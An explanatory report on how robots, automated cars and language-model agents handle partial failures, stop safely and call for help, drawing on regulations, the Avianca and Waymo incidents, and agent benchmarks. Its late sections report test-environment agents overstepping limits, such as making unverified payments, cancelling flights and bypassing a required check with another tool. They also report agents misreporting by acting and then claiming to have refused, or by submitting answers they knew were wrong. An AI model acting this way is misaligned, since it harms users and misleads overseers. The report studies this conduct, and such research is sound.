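If the robot has a fallback when it leaves the dock, it will always have one, because it moves only when a new fallback exists at the end of the move and otherwise still has the old one. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that used a similar idea to keep its fallbacks available while a language model was still reasoning.

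The argument depends on the stored path remaining safe until the robot finishes following it. The robot therefore has to allow for people who might step into its way and plan a path it could follow with the equipment that would still work after a failure.

Suppose the shortest route to the ward passes through a 6-metre passage beside the emergency entrance, which the robot must be able to clear within 8 seconds. If its front scanner failed, it would have to reverse out at 0.6 metres per second, so it could cover only 4.8 metres in 8 seconds, even without allowing for braking. If the scanner failed in the last part of the passage, the robot couldn't get out in time, so it shouldn't enter. The hospital can choose a longer route, or fit another sensor so that the robot can reverse faster.

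Each extra fault the robot must allow for rules out more routes, so the designer has to choose which faults and pairs of faults to plan for.

Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to the choice of roads. They describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote driver to steer it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the driver can't control the car, the automated system isn't designed to drive there, and the car may have no safe way to stop.

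One paper proposes letting the car drive, with or without a remote driver, only where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre using a dedicated onboard system. An engineer then has to prove that the manoeuvre works when the radio link fails, rather than that the link will never fail, which is almost impossible to prove. The paper demonstrates the idea with a worked example, not with road trials.

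Kröger and Brettin consider a similar restriction that would keep a car away from places where every available stop would be too dangerous, even if it can handle the road when everything works. This could exclude long bridges and tunnels without a shoulder, which would be a serious drawback for a commercial service.

### Who may end the stop

The hospital robot is now by the wall, with its delivery suspended. To resume, it needs evidence that the scanner works again, and somebody has to judge that evidence.

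According to Kröger and Brettin, the EU regulation allows a fully automated vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's self-checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person to interact with the system before it resumes. Under German rules, a remote supervisor reviews the manoeuvres that the car proposes and may suggest another. Under Swiss rules, if the car can't leave the minimal risk condition by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

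One reason to involve a person is that the original fault may also affect the system's self-check. If a car stopped because its software misclassified a scene, the same software may wrongly classify the scene as clear. A person may also notice a cause that the designers didn't include in the self-check, such as a plastic bag over a sensor.

A remote operator sees the scene mainly through the car's own sensors, so a bad camera can mislead both the operator and the car. Kröger and Brettin add that the operator may be watching several cars, and may have to understand an unfamiliar emergency within moments after a long idle period. They consider mistakes likely but expect them to become rarer with experience.

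Human confirmation is therefore most useful when the person has information the robot lacks. A nurse standing beside the hospital robot can see that the scanner's mount is hanging loose, or that a child the robot may not have detected is sitting behind it. She can't see a tilt of 1 degree, which the robot can measure against a cabinet at a known distance. The hospital should therefore require both the nurse's release and a passed test.

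### What the rules leave open

Kröger and Brettin looked for rules on what happens between the stop and the return to traffic, and found very few. The regulations specify when a car may set off again, but give almost no detail on how. They don't cover what to do if the fault can't be cleared, or if the car can still drive but has lost, say, its backup power supply. EU rules leave the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

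To show how much this omits, they listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from software errors and lost radio links to flash ice and interfering passengers. In two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, they drew up decision trees of yes-or-no questions for five of these reasons. In most cases the car could stop as intended. Many branches then ended with the car temporarily returning to the road, sometimes with a driving system that was still partly defective. The exercise supports their claim that the rules have a gap, but it can't show how often each outcome would occur in traffic.

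The motorway examples also show why a car needs more reason to leave a safe state than the end of the problem that made it stop. A car that stopped on the shoulder in heavy rain is back within its operational design domain once the rain ends, but to continue it has to join fast traffic from a standstill, which may be more dangerous than waiting for assistance.

The case for creeping to the shoulder is stronger if the car is in a traffic lane, but the remote operator's connection may drop, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move. Sometimes both staying and moving are unacceptably risky, and Kröger and Brettin warn that the operator's choice could then raise legal problems.

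### Preventing repeated switching

Setting a stricter threshold for resuming than for continuing, as described earlier, prevents some repeated switching. But an intermittent fault can produce a run of perfect readings that meets even a strict threshold, and each needless restart risks another stop.

Suppose the loose scanner passes two tests out of three. One pass is then weak evidence that the robot has recovered. If the tests were independent, the faulty scanner would have about a 4% chance of passing eight in a row. But they may not be independent, because a scanner that shifts only when the robot crosses a door sill can pass any number of tests while the robot stands still. The test should reproduce the conditions in which the fault appeared, for instance with a short, slow drive over a sill in an empty corridor.

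A time delay also helps. Drones commonly wait for a set time without a signal before they treat a radio link as lost, so a brief dropout doesn't send them home. The hospital robot can also ignore a radio gap of a tenth of a second, but it shouldn't wait before braking for a trolley. When a fault is dangerous, the robot should switch to the safety goal at once and delay only its return to the task.

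The robot should also keep a record of its earlier stops. After a scanner fault, the designers could let it resume normal operation once, at half speed for the first few minutes. If the scanners give conflicting readings again during the same shift, the robot should go back to the wall and stay there until a technician has tightened the mount.

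## Calling for help

The hospital robot is standing by the wall and needs somebody to come, because it can't tighten its loose scanner mount or deliver its medicine. A call for help can fail like any other action, so the designers have to plan who will receive it, what it will contain, how soon the robot needs an answer and what the robot will do if nobody answers. As before, all the hospital numbers are invented.

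### Three reasons to call

An agent may need information, physical help or somebody to take control.

| Purpose | Example | What the helper needs | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Ask which of two desks should receive the medicine | The answer, and a way to send it | Wait, or take the medicine back to the pharmacy |
| Physical help | Ask a nurse to collect the medicine | To be nearby with free hands | Stay by the wall and call someone else |
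| Handing over control | Ask a technician to drive the robot to the workshop | A reliable link, a clear view and training | Keep control and stay stopped |

SAE J3016, the classification of driving automation, has separate terms for two of these. As Brettin and colleagues quote it, remote assistance means giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it can't manage. The vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time over the radio link. If the link fails, a remotely driven car loses its driver, while a car receiving advice still has its own software to drive it.

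A handover also needs a definite moment when control passes. If the hospital robot gave up control as soon as it sent the call, nobody would be in control until the technician answered. The robot should keep control until the technician confirms taking over.

### What the message should contain

A helper needs to know what failed, what still works, what the agent is doing now, what it needs and by when. The hospital robot might send this to the ward:

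> Delivery robot 3 has a faulty front sensor and can't reach the ward. Its brakes and radio work. It is parked by the wall outside room 12 and will not move. Please collect the medicine from the top drawer by 15:30.

The nurse can tell from this that the robot is safe to approach and whether she has time to finish what she is doing. A technician would need different details, for instance that the front scanner measured 3.5 metres to a cabinet 3 metres away.

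### Choosing words that the listener will understand

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of small robots that assemble IKEA tables and ask a person for help when they get stuck, which happened about once every two minutes. A motion-capture system tracks every part. When a step fails, the software works out what a person could do to fix the problem, such as handing over a table leg. It then selects the best request from the sentences that a small grammar can produce.

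A simple method, S1, picks the sentence that best fits the intended action. It favours short sentences, so it may choose "Give me the white leg" when there are several white legs. A second method, S2, also considers what else the listener might take the sentence to mean:

chance of being understood = fit with the intended action ÷ total fit with all possible actions

Suppose there are two white legs, and "the white leg" scores 0.9 for fit with each (these scores are invented). The listener then has a 50% chance of picking the intended one. "The white leg that is on the black table" scores 0.8 for the intended leg and 0.1 for the other, so the chance rises to 89%. S1 chooses the short phrase because 0.9 is more than 0.8, while S2 chooses the long one.

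In an online test, people saw a picture of the scene and a request, and chose which of five videos showed the right response.

| Request | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| S1 | 52% |
| S2 | 64% |
| Written by a person | 94% |

Guessing would score 20%, so "Help me" gave people no useful information. S2 did much better, but still far worse than requests people wrote. Many listeners confused a leg "near" the black table with one "under" it.

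The researchers then tested the actual robots with 16 people, who worked on their own assembly task and helped when asked. With S2, people gave help without errors 78% of the time, compared with 57% when the robots only asked "Please help me". The share of requests that people eventually satisfied rose less, from 70% to 80%, because people who misunderstood could try again, and this difference could be due to chance. A precise request is therefore most useful when a wrong attempt does harm, such as when a nurse pushes a robot whose brakes are locked.

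The robots waited up to 60 seconds for help after each request. If none came, they moved on to another part of the assembly. This default works when the request is about a table leg, but not when the robot is blocking a fire door.

S2 uses one model of the listener, but listeners know different things. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested whether this matters with a browser game. One player wrote a help request for a robot, and others tried to follow it, some with extra information such as labels on the robot's parts. Of the 321 requests given to both groups, informed listeners succeeded with 77% and uninformed listeners with 60%.

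The gap was widest when listeners had to connect two robot parts with made-up names such as "Vornak".

| What the request contained | Informed listeners | Uninformed listeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names only | 89% | 7% |
| Names and visible descriptions | 94% | 58% |
| Visible descriptions only | 86% | 69% |

The writers chose their own wording, so some of the difference may be due to better writers. But nobody can find a Vornak without knowing what it looks like. The hospital robot should likewise ask for "the front scanner, the black dome near the floor", which both a technician and a visitor can understand.

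Requests written by three recent language models succeeded 74% of the time with informed listeners and 58% with uninformed ones, a similar gap. Ekpo and colleagues did not test whether the models would do better if they knew exactly who was listening. They also adapted S1 and S2 to choose from the human-written requests. S1's choices worked for 87.5% of informed listeners and 25% of uninformed ones, while S2's worked for 62.5% of each. Each method chose only eight requests, so these figures are very uncertain, but they illustrate how a request can become clearer to one group and less useful to another.

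### Avianca flight 52

Even a clear statement of a problem may not convey how urgent it is. On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel near John F. Kennedy airport in New York and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crew's calls in *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

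Bad weather had delayed traffic, and controllers had kept the plane circling in three places for a total of 77 minutes. The calls then went as follows:

- **8:44 p.m.** The first officer told a controller, "I think we need priority."
- **8:46 p.m.** He said they could circle for about five more minutes, and then that they no longer had the fuel to reach Boston, their alternate airport. A second controller was starting a phone call to the next control unit and missed part of this. He passed on the five-minute limit but not the news about Boston.
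- **8:54 p.m.** The next unit told the plane to fly a full circle to make room for other traffic.
- **9:09 p.m.** The flight engineer told his colleagues, "they are giving us priority."
- **9:23 p.m.** The plane met wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and the crew abandoned the landing. The captain told the first officer to report an emergency. The first officer confirmed the new heading and added that they were running out of fuel. The tower answered "okay" but did not tell the next controller.
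- **9:26 p.m.** A controller planned to take the plane about 15 miles out before its next approach, and asked if that was fine with its fuel. The first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much."
- **9:32 p.m.** The engines began to fail. The plane crashed about two minutes later.

The NTSB blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and for failing to communicate the emergency. It also cited poor traffic management and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel.

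The crew had reported what was wrong but never used the word "emergency" on the radio. They needed to say when they had to be on the ground. The only deadline they gave was how long they could circle, which a controller could appear to meet by letting them leave the holding pattern.

The captain asked repeatedly whether the first officer had told the controllers, and the first officer said yes. Neither checked what the controllers had understood. The full circle at 8:54 was evidence that controllers were treating the plane as routine traffic, and the NTSB says it should have prompted the crew to repeat how critical their fuel was.

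The hospital robot's designers should agree with the staff on a few levels of urgency and define what each one requires. A nurse who receives an urgent call could reply "coming now" or "can't come", since "OK" might mean only that she has seen the message. If she replies "coming now" and nobody arrives within three minutes, the robot should call again and alert someone else.

### Planning around the people who can help

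A robot can plan to ask for help before anything breaks down. CoBot, a wheeled robot from Carnegie Mellon University, can't open doors because it has no arms, and it may lose track of its exact position. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through a Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, paired it with a visitor who didn't know the building. The visitor could open doors and read their labels, and the robot could plan the route and provide information. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) later deployed CoBot in an office building with several floors, where it carried out users' requests and asked for help when needed.

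Such a robot does better if it also considers where people are likely to be. In a 2011 paper, Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and Anind Dey studied how robots can learn the accuracy and availability of their helpers. Suppose the hospital robot's shortest route takes 3 minutes but has a closed door. By day, there is a 90% chance that somebody can open it immediately, and otherwise the robot waits 10 minutes, so the trip takes 4 minutes on average. At night, the chance falls to 40% and the average rises to 9 minutes. A longer route with automatic doors always takes 6 minutes, so the robot should use the short route by day and the long one at night.

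The same reasoning applies to where the robot stops after a failure. If the robot can safely reach a wall near the nurses' station, that may be a better place to stop than a slightly closer wall in an empty corridor.

### Asking when several actions remain plausible

The earlier rule for giving up the task weighs the cost of switching against the risk of carrying on. A robot that follows spoken or written instructions also has to decide when an instruction is too unclear to act on. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a method called KnowNo for robots whose plans come from a language model. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of answers with a chosen probability of including the right one. It works like this:

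1. The designers collect example situations, say 400, and label the right action in each.
2. For each example, the language model proposes four actions, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each choice a probability.
3. The program calculates an error score for each example, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
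4. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the threshold, q. With N examples and a target success rate of 1 − ε, the position of q in the list is (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and a target of 85%, q is the 341st score.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

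Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.3. A pharmacist tells the hospital robot to leave the medicine "at the desk" on a ward with two desks. The model gives 0.50 to the east desk and 0.35 to the west desk, so the robot keeps both and asks for help. On a ward with one desk, the model gives that desk 0.85 and the robot goes there.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its error score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The probability that the set contains the right action is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model will leave more actions in the set and make the robot ask for help more often.

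In practice, Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold to be 99% confident that the guarantee held for the particular examples they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step so that the guarantee covered the whole task.

The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds the most probable actions to a set until their total probability passes a chosen level. Both methods used the same language model, and the researchers adjusted the simpler rule to plan about as well as KnowNo.

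| Task | Success with KnowNo | Success without help | How often KnowNo asked | How often the simpler rule asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting toy food | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps | 72% of steps |
| Handling objects in a kitchen | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials | 81% of trials |

KnowNo clearly reduces needless questions, but it still asks for help often. It asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. In the kitchen task, replacing the language model with the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the help rate from 67% to 86%. The method guarantees a success rate but does not limit the number of calls for help.

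Later work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that it leaves fewer actions in the set. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has a model list what the person might have meant, then judges each action against each meaning. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), mentions work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. The distinction affects whom to call, because the pharmacist can explain which desk she meant but may not know how to get the robot past a broken door.

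KnowNo's guarantee is weakest after a partial failure. It depends on the text given to the language model describing the surroundings correctly, and a tilted scanner can make that text wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If a sensor is faulty in 1% of them, the robot could choose wrongly every time that happened and still meet its 85% target. The robot therefore needs its sensor monitor, whose alarm should trigger a call for help even when the model is confident.

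### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Cyprus Mail, videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later.

Waymo gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. When the city urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves.

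The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could often handle a dark signal. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of cars that stopped or how long they waited, so it's hard to judge how well the confirmation system handled the demand.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy is to send the cars information about power outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce calls in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks, which is safe only if the operators rarely corrected the cars. It also wouldn't help with a different event that affects many cars at once, such as an earthquake.

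In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to cars that stop in a traffic lane while they wait for assistance. He argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for where and how a car stops. He speculates that the outage may have cut off wireless communication, the cars may have rejected the operators' suggestions, or Waymo may have managed the queue badly. Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free particular cars first, which a system that handles each car separately could miss.

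Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Cyprus Mail that she wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told the paper that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Both want additional permit requirements for large fleets. California's regulators said they were looking into the incident.

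### When everyone calls at once

A backlog can form quickly even when operators normally have spare capacity. In a hypothetical fleet, a thousand vehicles share 50 operators, and each call takes two minutes, so the operators can answer 1,500 calls an hour. On a normal day the vehicles make 750 calls an hour, and almost nobody waits.

Then a blackout raises the rate to 3,000 calls an hour, or 50 a minute. Every minute, 25 more callers join the queue than leave it. If calls continue at this rate, 250 vehicles are waiting after ten minutes, and a new caller waits about ten minutes. Even if the rate then drops to normal, the operators need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

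The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting vehicle doesn't make another call. If every moving vehicle calls three times an hour, the queue levels off when half the fleet has stopped. The 500 vehicles still moving then make 1,500 calls an hour, as many as the operators can answer. Of the 500 stopped vehicles, 450 are waiting, for about 18 minutes each, and operators are helping the other 50. The result is worse if stopped vehicles block others and cause them to call too.

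The company could double the number of operators, but most of them would be idle on a normal day. It could also apply one operator's answer to every vehicle at the same intersection.

Sorting calls by urgency helps the vehicles in the most danger. Suppose one call in ten comes from a vehicle in a dangerous position, such as on a tram track. These 300 urgent calls an hour take up a fifth of the operators' time. With 50 operators on two-minute calls, one becomes free every 2.4 seconds on average, so urgent callers moved to the front of the queue wait only a few seconds. The other vehicles wait longer, and the method fails if every vehicle marks its call as urgent.

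### What to do while waiting

The robot should be in a position where it can wait by the time it needs the answer. A car approaching a dark traffic signal should send its question early and wait clear of the intersection if no answer has come. If calls usually take ten minutes to answer, a question sent at the stop line comes too late.

A system that has called for help must not treat silence as permission to carry on. The hospital robot stays by the wall until somebody releases it. If the ward hasn't answered within two minutes, the robot calls the porters' desk, then the technician on duty. If its charge is running low, it can switch off its screen and motors to keep the radio on.

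The robot should also keep its call for help up to date. If a passing porter takes the medicine to the ward, the robot should cancel its request so that a nurse doesn't make a needless trip. Answers can go out of date too. An operator who says "go ahead" may be looking at a picture from before an ambulance arrived. Each answer should therefore have an expiry time, and before acting on one, the robot should check that nothing important has changed.

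### What limits the helper

*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that too many questions overload an operator. It also reports that a specific question, such as whether one object is to the left of another, works better than asking the person to reword the whole instruction.

Bystanders may also be unwilling to help. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), 21 participants found a robot's spoken requests clear, but four found them disruptive and five disliked having a robot ask them for help. One worried about being hurt by the robot for refusing.

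Helpers make mistakes too, but KnowNo's guarantee holds only if they always answer correctly. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and people answer 5% of its questions incorrectly, a guaranteed success rate of 85% drops to about 82%.

The person who receives the call can't always do the task. In the furniture experiment, about half of the requests were to hand a part to a robot, which people found difficult even after practice. Tellex and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask for an easier action, such as putting the part on the ground nearby. The researchers also had to step in 19 times to prevent possible damage to the robots and 15 times because old software was stuck in a loop. A nurse who can collect medicine from a drawer can't repair a program, so the hospital needs a technician on call whenever the robot is running.

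## Whether language-model agents stop and ask

In our invented hospital example, the robot is now parked by the wall, and a technician asks a scheduling agent to cancel its 4 p.m. delivery and book another robot to make it. The agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as the hospital's timetable. It has no wheels or scanners, but it can still have a partial failure.

| Partial failure | Example | Safe response |
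| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool returns errors | The booking tool stops working after the agent has cancelled the old delivery | Restore the old booking if possible and tell the technician |
| A permission is missing | The agent may cancel deliveries but not book the other robot | Cancel nothing and ask someone who can book it |
| The instructions lack a fact | The robot has two deliveries at 4 p.m. | Ask which one to move |
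| The agent's context (the text it is working from) is unreliable | The agent read the timetable an hour ago, and others have changed it since | Save a record of its progress and read the timetable again before changing anything |

A software agent can stop by no longer using its tools, but this may leave work half finished. The agent is therefore in a safe state only when no change is half done and a person knows what has happened.

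The agent can make a safe state easier to reach by checking that another robot is free before it cancels anything. It should also leave irreversible steps until last. If undoing a step requires the broken tool, the agent should leave everything as it is and report the situation. Stopping silently is also dangerous, because the technician will assume the delivery is booked.

### Asking about missing facts

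In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for facts they need. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators then created three to five gaps in each task by removing necessary facts, making them ambiguous or contradicting them. One task, for instance, is to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor race, but "quick" is not defined.

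The agent can't guess the missing facts or find them in its files, but it can ask another language model that plays a person. That model supplies a fact only if the question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The agent can discover most gaps only while doing the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not inspect the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access.

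The benchmark scores the questions as follows:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps, and four of them each address a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The average of the two is 44%, but its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

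In the next table, a model has solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
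| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The drop is partly due to the scoring, because an agent fails a task if it misses one gap. The database tasks have four gaps on average. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each gap would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. This is close to Opus 4.6's 39%, so a model can ask about most gaps and still fail most tasks.

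The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models tested asked fewer than two questions per task on average, although the tasks had almost four gaps each. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many of them were too broad or badly aimed.

These scores are out of date. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard. An earlier version, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, with 27.67% of tasks solved. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The newer list doesn't name its measure, but it is probably still the percentage of tasks solved.

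Better coding alone is unlikely to explain this rise, because the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models almost never solved without asking. However, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers may have trained their models on them or on similar ones. Comparing scores on the public tasks with scores on the 100 hidden ones would help show whether they did.

### Training a model to ask

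Trinh and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher reward, on Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind. The reward for each attempt was:

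0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of gaps found

In a task with four gaps, three relevant questions about different gaps and two irrelevant ones earn 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. Solving the task earns nothing extra, but the trained models still solved more of the test tasks. They also asked more precise questions and found more gaps. The models trained only on database tasks or only on software tasks also asked better questions in the other domain, although these gains were smaller.

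The evidence doesn't quite establish Trinh and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. Every task in both domains contains several gaps, so a model could also improve by learning to expect them. The reward also encourages speculative questions. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.55 to the reward and an irrelevant one subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%. Because no task was complete, the results don't show whether the trained model would also ask when nothing was missing. With only 30 test tasks per domain, small gains could also be due to chance.

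The result is encouraging in one respect for failures that arise mid-task, because the model had to discover most gaps while working. But the gaps were there from the start, the tools kept working, and the simulated person was always available. The training also does not reward undoing a step or reporting a fault. A scheduling agent trained this way might ask a good question about the 4 p.m. delivery but still leave it cancelled when the booking tool fails.

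### Holding back when action would be wrong

*AGENTABSTAIN*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a broken tool or a missing detail. To pass, an agent must complete the unaltered task and, on the altered one, refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

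A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message declines the task. Checking both matters because an agent can do the damage and then say that it has stopped.

Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, barely ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline. The next table gives the percentage of pairs passed when the problem appeared only after the model had started work.

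| Model | A tool fails | Sources conflict | A risk emerges | All eight kinds of problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.2 | 36.7 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 30.0 | 60.7 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.1 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 36.9 |
| Average of 17 models | 55.6 | 27.6 | 55.5 | 45.7 |

Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences mean little, but conflicting sources were clearly the hardest. In one task, a file's own data gives its version as 2024, while the official registry gives 2025. Each record looks normal on its own, whereas a failed tool may return an error message. The hospital robot has the same difficulty when its scanners disagree.

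The agents were no more careful when they could do damage. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. A well-designed agent would be more cautious about making changes.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, solved fewer than 30% of the HiL-Bench tasks, so today's leading models may do better here too. HiL-Bench can't confirm this, because every task in it has gaps and none involves broken tools.

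### Agents that improvise

In 59.9% of the runs where the agents should have held back, they did so and explained why. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't make clear that they had declined. They went ahead without objecting in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused.

Several of these runs show agents meeting an obstacle and finding a way past it:

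- Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, which left the simulated traveller without a flight.
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for verifying payments was missing and sent $500 anyway.
- Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.
- Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to get around a required check.

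In a similar case from HiL-Bench, GPT-5.4 had information that a database column didn't exist, but wrote a query that used the column anyway. All of these cases come from test environments. They show that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared during the work, the agent had already received information that should have led it to stop, so giving it more information would often not be enough. A separate program can block the action, much as the braking monitor stops the hospital robot. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool when the agent lacks clear instructions, verification or authority. The agent must then ask, run a limited check or hand over the task.

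The timetable software could let the scheduling agent cancel a delivery only after a replacement is booked. This would protect the ward even if the language model misses the problem, but only against mistakes the designers foresaw.

### How often a coding agent asks in ordinary use

Anthropic studied how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The data on questions and interruptions come from 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

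These figures show that a widely used agent stops to ask, and does so more often on harder work. They don't show whether it asks when it should, because nobody counted the times it needed to ask and didn't. In HiL-Bench's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the GPT and Gemini models in the main comparison, yet it asked about only 35% of the gaps.

The reasons for stopping are also informative. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, another company's summary, gives these as the most common reasons on each side:

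| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | Claude seemed stuck or slow | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Offering a choice of approaches is useful, but it isn't a response to a failure. Users' most common reason for interrupting suggests that Claude sometimes carried on without facts it needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions were low-risk and reversible, so the study also provides little evidence of how agents behave when a mistake can't be undone.

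### Why agents fail to ask

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't detect that anything is missing. It may also detect the gap but carry on because its training rewarded finished tasks.

The GPT models in HiL-Bench fit the first explanation better. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. In the database tasks, at least three quarters of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs, and this share barely changed when the models had someone to ask. A model that treats a wrong definition of "quick" as correct has no reason to ask about it. Agents' low scores on AgentAbstain's tasks with conflicting sources also suggest that they often miss the problem.

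Other failures are harder to explain that way. Even when it could ask someone, Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking some material as confidential and then produced the material. The 74% figure from AgentAbstain is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a model can receive information without grasping what it implies.

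Liu and colleagues found almost no relation, within pairs of tasks, between how well models complete tasks and how well they hold back, which suggests that poor asking is not only a lack of general ability. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. Differences in training could explain this pattern, but neither study examined how the companies trained their models, so the link to rewards for completion is an inference.

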